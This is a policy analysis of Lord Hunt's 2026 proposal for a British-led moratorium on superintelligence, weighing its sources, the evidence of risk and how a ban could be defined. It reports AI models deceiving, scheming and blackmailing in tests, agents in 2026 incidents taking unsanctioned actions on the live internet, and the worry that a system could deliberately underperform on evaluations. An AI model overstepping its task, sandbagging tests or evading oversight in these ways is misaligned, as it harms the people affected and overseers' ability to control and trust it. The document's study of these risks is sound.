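# Lord Hunt's call for a British-led moratorium on superintelligence

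## What Lord Hunt proposed and where the proposal came from

In February 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath called on the United Kingdom to lead an international moratorium on artificial superintelligence. Hunt is a Labour member of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament. Artificial superintelligence (ASI, or simply superintelligence) means AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody had built it when he wrote, but several leading AI companies had declared it their goal. A moratorium, unlike a permanent ban, halts work only until certain conditions are met.

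Lord Hunt made his case in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, an opinion article for the newsletter Transformer. It came out in the week of 16 February, as ministers, company heads and researchers gathered in New Delhi for the AI Impact Summit, and he addressed it to them as much as to the British government.

Hunt is a former health administrator, not a technologist. He served as a minister under Tony Blair, Gordon Brown and Keir Starmer and was once Deputy Leader of the House of Lords. He is a Labour and Co-operative peer, so he represents both Labour and its long-standing ally, the small Co-operative Party. He was a senior figure in the governing party when he made the call, but he no longer held office, and his call did not commit the government to anything.

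Transformer covers the politics of advanced AI for specialist readers. In April 2026 it reported over 11,000 subscribers and described itself as an editorially independent project of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism (Transformer, 2026). Transformer has disclosed in its own reporting that Tarbell has taken money from the Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit that organised the public statement with which Hunt's article opens. The funding shows how small the circle of organisations around the proposal is, but it is not evidence that anyone steered Hunt's text.

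### The argument of the article

Hunt begins with a call for a prohibition on superintelligence, made in late 2025 by a coalition of scientists, religious leaders and public figures. He wants the governments in New Delhi to listen to it, even as they compete for AI companies' investment. He then cites warnings from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic; the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service; the government's AI Security Institute; and the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that 30 countries first commissioned after a summit in 2023.

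Most of these warnings concern loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. In a January 2026 briefing for peers, the House of Lords Library described two routes to it. On the passive route, people stop supervising the system properly, perhaps because its decisions are too fast or opaque to follow, because they trust it too much, or because competition pushes organisations to automate more than they can oversee. On the active route, the system undermines its overseers, either because someone designed it to or because its behaviour conflicts with what its makers intended. The Library added that experts disagreed about when, if ever, active loss of control would become a significant risk.

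The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government body that tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour and studies how to keep them under control. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Labour renamed it in 2025. It tests models by voluntary agreement and cannot compel a company to hand one over.

Hunt writes that AI companies are racing, each speeding up because its competitors do. Demis Hassabis, who runs the UK-based Google DeepMind, had said at Davos in January that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. Hunt sees no sign that the companies can or will pause by themselves, and he concludes that governments have to act.

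The article's argument depends on this step. If every firm would like a slower race but none can slow down alone without falling behind, then alarm from inside the industry is a reason for outside intervention, not a sign that the industry will fix the problem itself. But governments face the same problem. A state that halts its own laboratories faces rivals that have not halted theirs, so Hunt needs to explain why states can slow down when firms cannot.

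His explanation rests on self-interest. Countries are increasingly building AI into their armed forces, and those leading an arms race in superintelligence could lose control of their own military systems. He argues that no nation has an interest in that, and cites two arms treaties from the Cold War and post-Cold War periods as proof that rivals can reach agreement in bad times. Much of his case depends on the claim about self-interest, which he argues only briefly. A government that trusts its own engineers, or that expects a rival to get there first, might see the danger and continue anyway. Hunt concedes that the major military powers have "a clear incentive" to seek a decisive advantage.

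Hunt presents Britain as the country that could start the talks. He cites its early standards for in vitro fertilisation, the AI summits it began in 2023, AISI, and its record of helping to negotiate treaties on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, land mines and the arms trade. These are good credentials for convening talks, but they give Britain no leverage over the American and Chinese laboratories that lead in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and Hunt does not claim that they do.

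He ends by arguing that Britain need not sacrifice growth, because it can let beneficial applications flourish and regulate only the most powerful models.

### What he asked for

The article contains several different requests, which makes it hard to turn into an instruction for a civil servant. The headline is about a moratorium on superintelligence *research*. The subheading is about Britain leading a pause on "the development of the world's most advanced AI models". In the body, Hunt discusses a moratorium on *developing* superintelligence, and near the end he recommends "targeted regulation" of the most powerful models.

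Suppose a company plans to train a successor to its best chatbot. It would have to stop under the subheading's wording, but under the body's wording only if the successor counts as work on superintelligence. Targeted regulation would let it go ahead once it had satisfied the regulator. A university group that publishes theory about self-improving systems but builds nothing would need to worry only about the headline's wording.

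Editors usually write headlines and subheadings, so the body text is a better guide to what Hunt himself wants. Even there, his wording shifts between a moratorium, a prohibition "for the foreseeable future", and safeguards so that superintelligence development "only proceeds in a safe and controllable manner". The last of these would allow development to continue.

His speech to the Lords on 29 January, which shares much of its wording with the article, had the same ambiguity. He urged ministers to build safeguards into the development of superintelligence, and a few minutes later to think about a moratorium on it. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, a Labour colleague, teased him for hiding the debate's real purpose behind "a rather confusing title".

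Hunt probably meant that work on superintelligence should stop now and resume only when there is good reason to think it safe, while ordinary regulation covers powerful models that fall short of superintelligence. This reading makes the parts of his proposal consistent, and it is close to the position of the statement he starts from and of the campaign group that helped him. But he does not spell it out. He also does not define superintelligence, name a technical threshold, say who would inspect the laboratories or who would decide that the halt could end, or consider what Britain should do if the United States or China refuses.

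### The Superintelligence Statement

The demand that opens Hunt's article dates from 22 October 2025, when, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) recorded, the Future of Life Institute released an open statement with a long list of prominent names. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, or Superintelligence Statement, is a single sentence. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to stay in force until two conditions hold:

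1. a "broad scientific consensus" has formed that developers will build it "safely and controllably";
2. the project has "strong public buy-in".

The sentence puts the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence. Developers have to wait until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe, and supporters of the prohibition do not have to keep showing that it is dangerous. Scientific consensus and public buy-in are both required, so neither scientists nor the public could end the prohibition without the other's agreement. The wording does not specify who would measure the consensus or which public has to buy in.

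Even the signatories describe it differently. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, signed it and then said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". In the press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), he presents it as a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology that, according to its developers, might cause human extinction. Hunt calls much the same thing a moratorium. The practical difference is small, since under either description nobody may build superintelligence yet. But a government that wants to attract AI investment would accept a "safety requirement" more easily, which may be partly why Hunt also talks about safeguards.

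The definition of superintelligence also varies. A note above the Statement defines it as systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the threshold in Hardin's release is "most cognitive tasks". A prohibition based on "most" would take effect earlier and cover more systems.

The organisers sought a broad range of signatories. The first included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump, both signed. The list also included evangelical leaders, a papal adviser on AI, the businessmen Richard Branson and Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex.

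More than 800 public figures had signed the Statement at its launch, according to Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban*. By that evening the Future of Life Institute was reporting more than 15,000 signatures, and later in the autumn the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* put the number at 50,000. The Statement's page later listed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Roughly 70 per cent of the signatures therefore arrived within weeks of the launch. The list is good evidence that the worry crosses political and religious lines, but most signatories are not scientists, so it is weak evidence of how close scientists are to a consensus.

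The Institute released a poll of Americans with the Statement. In the poll, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, and 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because the 95 per cent will include some people with no opinion, and those who oppose unregulated development may want anything from a labelling rule to a ban. The 64 per cent figure is the one relevant to a moratorium. It is a clear majority, but the poll comes from an organisation with a stake in the answer and describes opinion in the United States, not Britain.

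### ControlAI and the January debates

In Britain, the proposal is connected to ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group that Hunt names twice in his article. He had opened his Lords speech on 29 January by thanking the group "for the support it is giving me".

ControlAI had spent 2025 recruiting lawmakers. Friedman (2025), in *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*, reported that the number of supporters passed 100 in December, about a year into the effort. They came from both Houses of Parliament and the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and included Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary.

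By signing the campaign statement, the 100 lawmakers warned that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and asked the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The statement does not explicitly call for a moratorium. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and chief executive, goes further. He told Friedman that countries should prohibit superintelligence outright and negotiate an agreement to halt it everywhere. He also wants them to restrict its precursors, meaning the resources, skills and research goals that bring superintelligence closer and that governments can limit before it exists. A lawmaker could sign the statement and still think Miotti's programme unworkable, so the 100 signatures show support for regulation but not necessarily for his programme.

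Later numbers need the same care because they count support for different requests. By the end of July 2026, more than 125 lawmakers were backing a campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence as a security threat (Fortune, 2026). Fewer put their names to a request for an actual ban. In September, just over 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill by the MP Alex Sobel, and the government declined (Stan, 2026).

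Miotti's use of the phrase "targeted regulation" also helps explain the puzzling end of Hunt's article. For Miotti, targeted regulation includes the prohibition. It is targeted because it applies to superintelligence and its precursors but not to specialised AI for science or medicine. If Hunt adopted the phrase in that sense, his closing paragraphs do not retreat from the moratorium, though a minister unfamiliar with Miotti's usage would be unlikely to realise this.

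Before the article there were three occasions in the Lords, all in January 2026:

- **8 January.** Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, led a short debate on how the government would keep advanced AI "safe and controllable", as the record on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes debates, shows. He too thanked ControlAI for help with his speech. In the text carried by Westminster Brief he asked the government to acknowledge a risk of extinction, to prevent the development of superintelligence on British soil and to champion an international agreement against it.
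- **26 January.** Hunt used an oral question, a brief exchange with a minister in the chamber, to ask what plans the government had "to regulate the development of superintelligent AI", in the wording on Parallel Parliament.
- **29 January.** Hunt led a short debate of his own. This time, as Parallel Parliament records, he asked about plans for "an international moratorium on the development of superintelligent AI".

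Debates of this kind end with a minister's reply and no vote, so they put an idea on the record without showing how many peers support it. In three days Hunt went from asking about regulation to asking about a moratorium, and the article contains both requests.

Much of the article repeats the speech of 29 January. Both include the same passages from Amodei, Hassabis's remark at Davos, the two arms treaties and the complaint that the companies have thrown caution to the wind. For the newsletter, Lord Hunt added the Superintelligence Statement, the summit in New Delhi and a longer account of Britain's record in treaty-making.

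His case for British leadership was also already in circulation. In December a Labour supporter of the campaign had argued, in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, that Britain was "uniquely well placed" to lead negotiations on an international prohibition "for the foreseeable future", citing AISI as the main reason. Campaign groups routinely brief sympathetic politicians, and an argument is no weaker for having come from a briefing. But Fairfax, LabourList and Hunt were mostly presenting the same campaign's case, so they should not be counted as three independent voices.

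### The summit in New Delhi

The AI Impact Summit ran from 16 to 20 February 2026. *King's academics share priorities for global AI summit in India* (Keating, 2026) described it as the fourth of its kind and the first in a developing economy. Britain had held the first at Bletchley Park in 2023, where governments signed a declaration acknowledging the risk of losing control of AI. Seoul followed in 2024 and Paris in 2025. By the Paris summit, the emphasis had moved to inclusivity and sustainability, and the British government did not sign the closing text.

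The New Delhi summit went further in that direction. Indian officials expected a quarter of a million people at the conference and its exhibition, and the programme had seven themes, including science and human capital. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), written during the summit, said that safety, which had once defined these meetings, was competing for attention with promises to spread more powerful AI faster. It predicted that such a crowded event would produce no meaningful agreement on governance. It also called a global treaty on AI "a distant dream" and considered any attempt at one without the United States and China a non-starter.

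The governments that met in New Delhi did not agree to halt the development of superintelligence. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes a decisive shift from hazards to spreading AI's benefits around the world, and BOOM's *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit* describes "a wave of investment announcements" as the week's main product. Hunt had warned in his article that countries competing for the companies' money would find it hard to listen to a call for prohibition. Britain had founded this series of summits to discuss the danger he was writing about, but by the fourth summit his proposal no longer had much chance of a hearing there.

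## Judging whether the danger justifies a halt

Before a government shuts down part of an industry, it needs to know how likely the harm is and what that estimate is based on. None of the four authorities Hunt cites (Amodei, the head of MI5, AISI and the International AI Safety Report) calls for a moratorium, and they differ a good deal in how much evidence they offer.

### Hunt's four authorities

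Amodei published his essay on 26 January 2026, three days before Hunt's speech. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay was worth reading more for its remedies than for its warnings, but Hunt used only the warnings.

Amodei builds his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* around the question of what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appeared in one country around 2027 and worked ten times as fast as everyone else. They might have hostile aims of their own. Terrorists might use them, or a dictator or company might use them to seize power. Even if they were peaceful, they might put much of the world out of work or change it too quickly for societies to adjust. Amodei thinks AI of this kind, which he calls "powerful AI", could be one or two years away,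 but could also take considerably longer.

Amodei takes a middle position on loss of control. He rejects the view that there is nothing to fear because models will do what their makers trained them to do, since developers have already seen models deceive, scheme, cheat and resort to blackmail. He also disagrees with those who say that disaster is close to inevitable. They argue that a model trained to pursue many different goals will learn that power helps with nearly all of them, and will end up seeking power over people. Amodei thinks they mistake a tidy story for a proof. In his experience, models pick up a jumble of humanlike traits from the text they learn from and do not pursue one goal single-mindedly.

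He believes, more modestly, that models are unpredictable, that some of their strange behaviour will be persistent and destructive, and that the damage it could do grows with their abilities. He calls this "a real risk with a measurable probability", but he does not put a number on it, and he thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully. He is open about extrapolating from observed misbehaviour to catastrophe, writing, "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood."

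Amodei also rejects Hunt's proposed moratorium. He wants limited rules for now and says that much heavier intervention would need "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". He calls stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian states would carry on. Hunt can fairly cite him on the danger, but a minister who read the essay would also find this argument against a moratorium.

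The MI5 warning comes from director-general Ken McCallum's annual threat lecture in October 2025. Hunt closely paraphrases McCallum's description of a potential future risk from autonomous AI systems that may evade human oversight and control, but overstates its place in the lecture by calling it one of McCallum's key concerns. McCallum spent most of his time on terrorism and hostile states, raised autonomous AI as something MI5 should think about early, and said he was not forecasting film plots. He gave no evidence and no probability. The lecture is a reason to believe MI5 considers the risk worth planning for, but it provides little basis for judging how likely that risk is.

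The AI Security Institute (AISI) has much more evidence. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*, AISI found that models outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would once have been beyond them. But the sentence Hunt quotes, about "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control", describes a worst case that AISI thinks possible, rather than a result of this research. AISI cannot measure such an event, only abilities that would make it easier.

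The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the broadest of the four. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and 30 countries and several international bodies nominated its panel. Hunt repeats its account of loss of control but leaves out its judgement that the systems of early 2026 could not yet cause it, although they were improving in relevant skills such as working autonomously. The report is not fully independent of AISI, because its secretariat includes AISI staff. In the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), Bengio's team stated that neither the report nor the panel endorses any particular policy. Bengio signed the Superintelligence Statement as an individual.

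### "Destroying all life on earth"

The most alarming words in Hunt's article are Amodei's, and Hunt has used them in two different ways. In the article, he applied them to powerful AI in general, which could end up "in the worst case even destroying all life on earth". In his speech of 29 January, as Parallel Parliament records it, he applied them to individuals making biological weapons, which might kill millions of people or, at the very worst, end up "destroying all life on earth".

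The speech is much closer to the essay than the article is, since the article omits the biology altogether. Amodei uses the phrase in his discussion of people who misuse AI to cause mass destruction, where he names biology as the field that worries him most. He is writing about "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses, which some scientists fear could spread unchecked. The speech is still a little loose, because the worst case applies to mirror life and not to biological weapons as a class.

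Hunt made a smaller slip of the same kind when he presented "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist" as a description of powerful AI. Amodei wrote those words about the imaginary people in his thought experiment. He set a lower bar for powerful AI itself, defining it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

The misplaced quotation matters because the two dangers call for different remedies. A model that helps a malicious amateur make a pathogen need not be superintelligent, so a ban on superintelligence could leave that danger in place. The natural responses to it are safeguards on existing models and controls on laboratory materials. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei writes that capable, persistent and poorly controlled AI is "a recipe for existential danger". That sentence would have supported Hunt's point better because it is about loss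 of control, which a moratorium is meant to prevent.

### What AI researchers think

In the January debate, Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat peer, told the Lords that in a 2022 survey of AI researchers, "a majority assigned at least a 10% chance" to superintelligence causing an outcome as bad as human extinction.

The research group AI Impacts ran that survey. It wrote to about 4,300 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them, or 17 per cent, replied. Whether Strasburger was right depends on which question he had in mind:

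| What AI Impacts asked about in 2022 | Median answer |
|---|---|
| The long-run effect of advanced AI being "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | 5% |
| Future AI advances causing human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same result | 10% |

The median answer to the question about control was 10 per cent, so at least half of those who answered gave 10 per cent or more, and Strasburger's claim roughly holds. On the question about an extremely bad long-run effect, 48 per cent gave 10 per cent or more, just short of a majority. "About half" would have been a fair summary. Two of the questions also counted permanent disempowerment, which people might survive.

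The answers are also inconsistent with each other. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall, yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. AI Impacts asked only some of its respondents about control, which may explain part of the gap, but the wording evidently matters a great deal. When Katja Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers and a response rate of about 15 per cent, the share giving a probability of at least 10 per cent ranged from 38 to 51 per cent, depending on the wording.

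Individual experts' estimates are no more consistent. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, quote two from Geoffrey Hinton: a 10 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and, in April 2024, a risk of "more than 50%". Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that "we all die" at about 50 per cent. Irving contributed to AISI's 2025 report, so he knows the test results well, but none of them yields a figure like that. These numbers are best read as reports of how worried informed people are. Many of them are very worried, which is reason enough to investigate, but it would be a mistake to treat 5 or 50 per cent as a measurement in a cost-benefit calculation.

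### The incidents of 2026 and AISI's letter

When Hunt wrote, most of the evidence of models misbehaving came from staged tests. That changed over the summer. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) described several cases in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. The cases included incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. In each case, people gave an agent a task, usually with some rules or a description of its surroundings, and left it alone for hours or days. The agent then chose a way of doing the task that nobody had anticipated.

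In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz referred to an internal OpenAI model hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. He thought the news should change people's views about how soon governments might need to intervene.

AISI's own case is the easiest to assess because it published the numbers. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* of August 2026, its staff ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, or about 8 per cent, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately made the conditions permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off, so the rate is a poor guide to how products behave in ordinary use. It is more troubling that specialists in dangerous AI behaviour, running a test they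 had designed, learned of the problem only after the fact. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the system on 28 July, investigated, and found out what the agents had been doing. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovery.

None of these incidents is a loss of control in the sense that concerns Hunt. The agents were pursuing tasks that people had given them, and in AISI's case people stopped them. But the incidents show that AI systems also overstep their instructions outside contrived experiments.

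AISI's directors gave the government a broader assessment in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), dated 29 November, and Burnham quoted from it to a committee of MPs the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors wrote that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". They concluded that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

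Part of their case is the speed of progress. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports AISI's figures on cybersecurity tasks. AISI had earlier found that the length of task a model could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved faster still. At the eight-month rate, task length grows not quite threefold in a year; at a five-month rate, it grows more than fivefold.

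The other part is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems with little or no human direction. The directors wrote that this "has come a lot closer in recent months". The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, explains why it would make control harder. Research speeds up as AI does more of it, and advances could arrive faster than people can measure new models' capabilities, assess the risks or test safeguards. Each generation of models would also have more influence over the design of the next. But AISI adds that people still set the research priorities and judge the results, and that progress could slow as well as speed up.

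The letter supports Hunt more strongly than anything he could cite in February, but whether it justifies a halt depends largely on how one reads "no reliable evidence". The directors say that nobody has shown the safeguards will work, but they do not claim that anyone has shown they will fail. That is enough for a prohibition by the standard of the Superintelligence Statement, though a government that expects proof of harm before it bans something would want more. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham asked for international agreement that humans must keep control of AI and did not ask for a halt.

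### The sceptics

Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern machine learning, doubts that today's methods lead to superintelligence. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer and crossbench peer, told the Lords in January that LeCun thinks superintelligence is a long way off and will not be built on language models, because language is only a small component of intelligence and the real world is complex and messy. Tarassenko himself placed general-purpose AI at the lowest of five levels on a scale devised by Google DeepMind, about equal to an unskilled person.

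That rating is now very hard to defend. In November, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196*, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. A narrower version of LeCun's argument still holds. Mathematics is an unusually good subject for a machine to practise on because a computer can check every step of an answer, whereas running a factory or a war offers no such check. So the proof does not show whether language models can handle the physical world. But an AI system might not need to be good at physical work to be dangerous. Amodei points out that it could operate existing machines through a computer, and that people already get a lot done through others they never meet.

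Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise a different objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI may transform society, as electricity and the internet did, but object to treating it as a separate species, a highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent entity. They argue that powerful inventions take decades to spread because organisations have to change how they work, which leaves time to adapt with familiar tools such as audits, liability and security practices. They would rather make society resilient to AI than try to stop anyone from building it.

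This is a good argument about the economy, where a model that can do a job often goes unused for years, but it is less convincing about AI laboratories. An AI company can start using its own model the day it finishes training, and most of the fear about recursive self-improvement concerns what happens inside a few such companies. The incidents at OpenAI and AISI also did not depend on the technology spreading.

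It is therefore important to know whether AI is already accelerating research inside those companies. The best evidence comes from an estimate that Anthropic commissioned from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Anthropic's models improved in one year by as much as they would previously have done in two, and METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". Salvaggio is sceptical because Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, and because the report appeared shortly before the company sold its shares to the public. A company about to sell shares benefits if investors believe its product is improving itself.

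His suspicion is reasonable, and outsiders cannot resolve it while the evidence stays secret. Anthropic did give investors a similar message, warning in its share prospectus that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #193*). Companies face legal penalties for misleading investors, but they also list even unlikely risks in such documents, so the warning adds only a little evidence.

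Many forecasters took METR's estimate seriously. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a future in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later explained that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, moved its dates earlier in November 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the American counterpart of AISI and now a member of OpenAI's board, said in an interview that without a slowdown there is a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Mowshowitz writes that Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 and that many people remain sceptical.

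Mowshowitz presents these revisions as responses to the METR report. If that is right, they are several readings of one partly redacted document, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it first seems. But AISI's measurements and the results in mathematics also support the wider trend, and they do not depend on METR.

### Three separate claims

Hunt's argument depends on three claims: that superintelligence could arrive soon, that nobody could reliably control it, and that a halt is the right response. The evidence for each is quite different, but people who accept one often assume the others.

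**Superintelligence could arrive soon.** This is now the best supported of the three claims. In January 2026 a peer told the Lords that general-purpose AI was at the level of an unskilled person, and by November AI had helped to settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Nobody knows whether progress will extend to every cognitive task, and forecasters have moved their dates before. But a substantial chance of superintelligence within a few years is enough to make planning urgent, even if the date is uncertain, and denying that there is such a chance would now take unusual confidence.

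Nobody has shown how to control superintelligence reliably, but the evidence does not support the stronger claim that nobody could. Bensinger and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, say that the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods is human extinction. Amodei thinks the odds of controlling it are good. Christiano falls somewhere between them. He thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of working, and hopes that AI systems will work out a solution along the way. All of them are reasoning about systems that do not exist, and experiments on weaker models cannot settle which of them is right. The incidents of 2026 are a reason not to be complacent, since they show that developers have trouble supervising the agents they already have, but they do not establish that the problem is insoluble.

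**A halt is the right response.** This claim does not follow from the other two, and several people who accept the danger reject a halt or doubt that it can work. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative former security minister, told the Lords that a moratorium would be "highly desirable" but thought it impossible in the short term because of the US position. Tarassenko thought it unenforceable. Christiano wants a different pause from Hunt's, in which the companies stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, particularly by China. Even Amodei has changed his position since January, and by the end of November The Straits Times was reporting his plan for a "speed limit" on AI improving itself.

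If AI Impacts' lower median is right, the chance of extinction or something comparable is 5 per cent. A halt that removed most of that risk would justify even very large delays to growth and medicine. But if only the more careful countries observed it, the halt might remove none of the risk, and could increase it by leaving the work to the least careful. The case for a moratorium therefore depends less on the exact size of the danger than on whether anyone can design a halt that works.

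## Deciding exactly what to stop

Hunt never defines superintelligence, and the government had already pointed to the difficulty of defining it. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister who answered his question on 26 January, called superintelligence a subject of "ongoing debate regarding its definition and whether it is achievable", as Parallel Parliament records.

The debate three days later supported her point. In Parallel Parliament's record, Lord Strasburger spoke of AI "far superior to the best human brains" and Lord Clement-Jones of AI that surpasses people in every domain. Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee spoke of systems that could outsmart experts, compromise national security and upend international stability. Strasburger and Clement-Jones were describing how clever a system is, while Foster was mostly describing how much damage it could do. A system might fit one description without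 fitting the other.

Most bans cover things that already exist and that an inspector can recognise, such as land mines, but nobody has built a superintelligence. If the people who fear it are right, nobody may be able to switch off the first one, so a test that works only on the finished system would come too late. The limit has to be set short of superintelligence, at a point that can be measured, and a company has to be able to tell before it starts a project whether the work would cross it. A limit set that early will also stop some harmless work.

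Suppose a laboratory in London trains a model that does much of its own AI research. The model proposes experiments, writes the code, runs it and uses the results to choose what to try next. In months of testing it has never deceived anyone, broken into a computer or resisted a shutdown. Outside AI research it is about as capable as an ordinary professional. Whether a moratorium would stop this laboratory depends on how legislators define what it bans.

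### Ability compared with people

Lord Tarassenko took his five-level scale from a Google DeepMind paper, which he said had the best definition of superintelligence. A level 1 system performs like an unskilled person. Levels 2, 3 and 4, called "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso", at least match the median, the top 10% and the top 1% of skilled adults. A level 5 or "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

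DeepMind applies the levels separately to narrow systems, built for one kind of task, and to general ones. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is already superhuman but narrow. A ban limited to general level 5 systems would not cover AlphaFold, and its scope would match what most people mean by superintelligence.

Testers such as AISI could apply the levels by setting a model a wide range of tasks and comparing its results with people's. But they could do this only once the model had been trained, and models are better at some tasks than others. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the checks on training runs that researchers gave them, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. It is hard to assign a level to such mixed results. If level 5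 means beating everyone at everything, one remaining weakness would keep a system below it, however dangerous the system's strengths. If an average is enough, the system's level depends on who picks the tasks.

The London model might be superhuman at AI research, but it is only competent in general, so the laboratory could carry on. The laboratory could also use the model to build a successor, and nobody would know the successor's level until it existed. Measuring a model's current ability is a poor way to predict how fast ability will change.

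### Capacity for harm

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind the bill that Alex Sobel introduced in September, avoids comparing AI with people. Clause 2 defines an AI system very broadly, as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance, so a spam filter might qualify. Clause 3 narrows this to systems that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes almost the same words from the bill as introduced.

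A security test suits Sobel's argument, made in an article for PoliticsHome, that the government must treat the threat from superintelligence as a national security priority. It lets ministers act on a threat without first settling what intelligence is. Clause 3 also applies to what a system "can" do, so a clean record does not exempt it.

It is hard to prove what a system can do. AISI can check whether a model breaks into a simulated network, but it cannot run a realistic test of whether the model could neutralise the British army. A system that could subvert the intelligence services might also be able to do badly in a test on purpose. There might be no evidence good enough for a court until the system causes damage.

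Clause 3 is also too wide because it does not require the system to act by itself. Out-Law reports that Sobel told the Commons superintelligence would be "an entity in its own right" and not a tool, but a tool could meet his bill's definition. For example, AI software that a hostile state wrote to blind British air defences might count as superintelligence even if it could do nothing else and officers gave every order.

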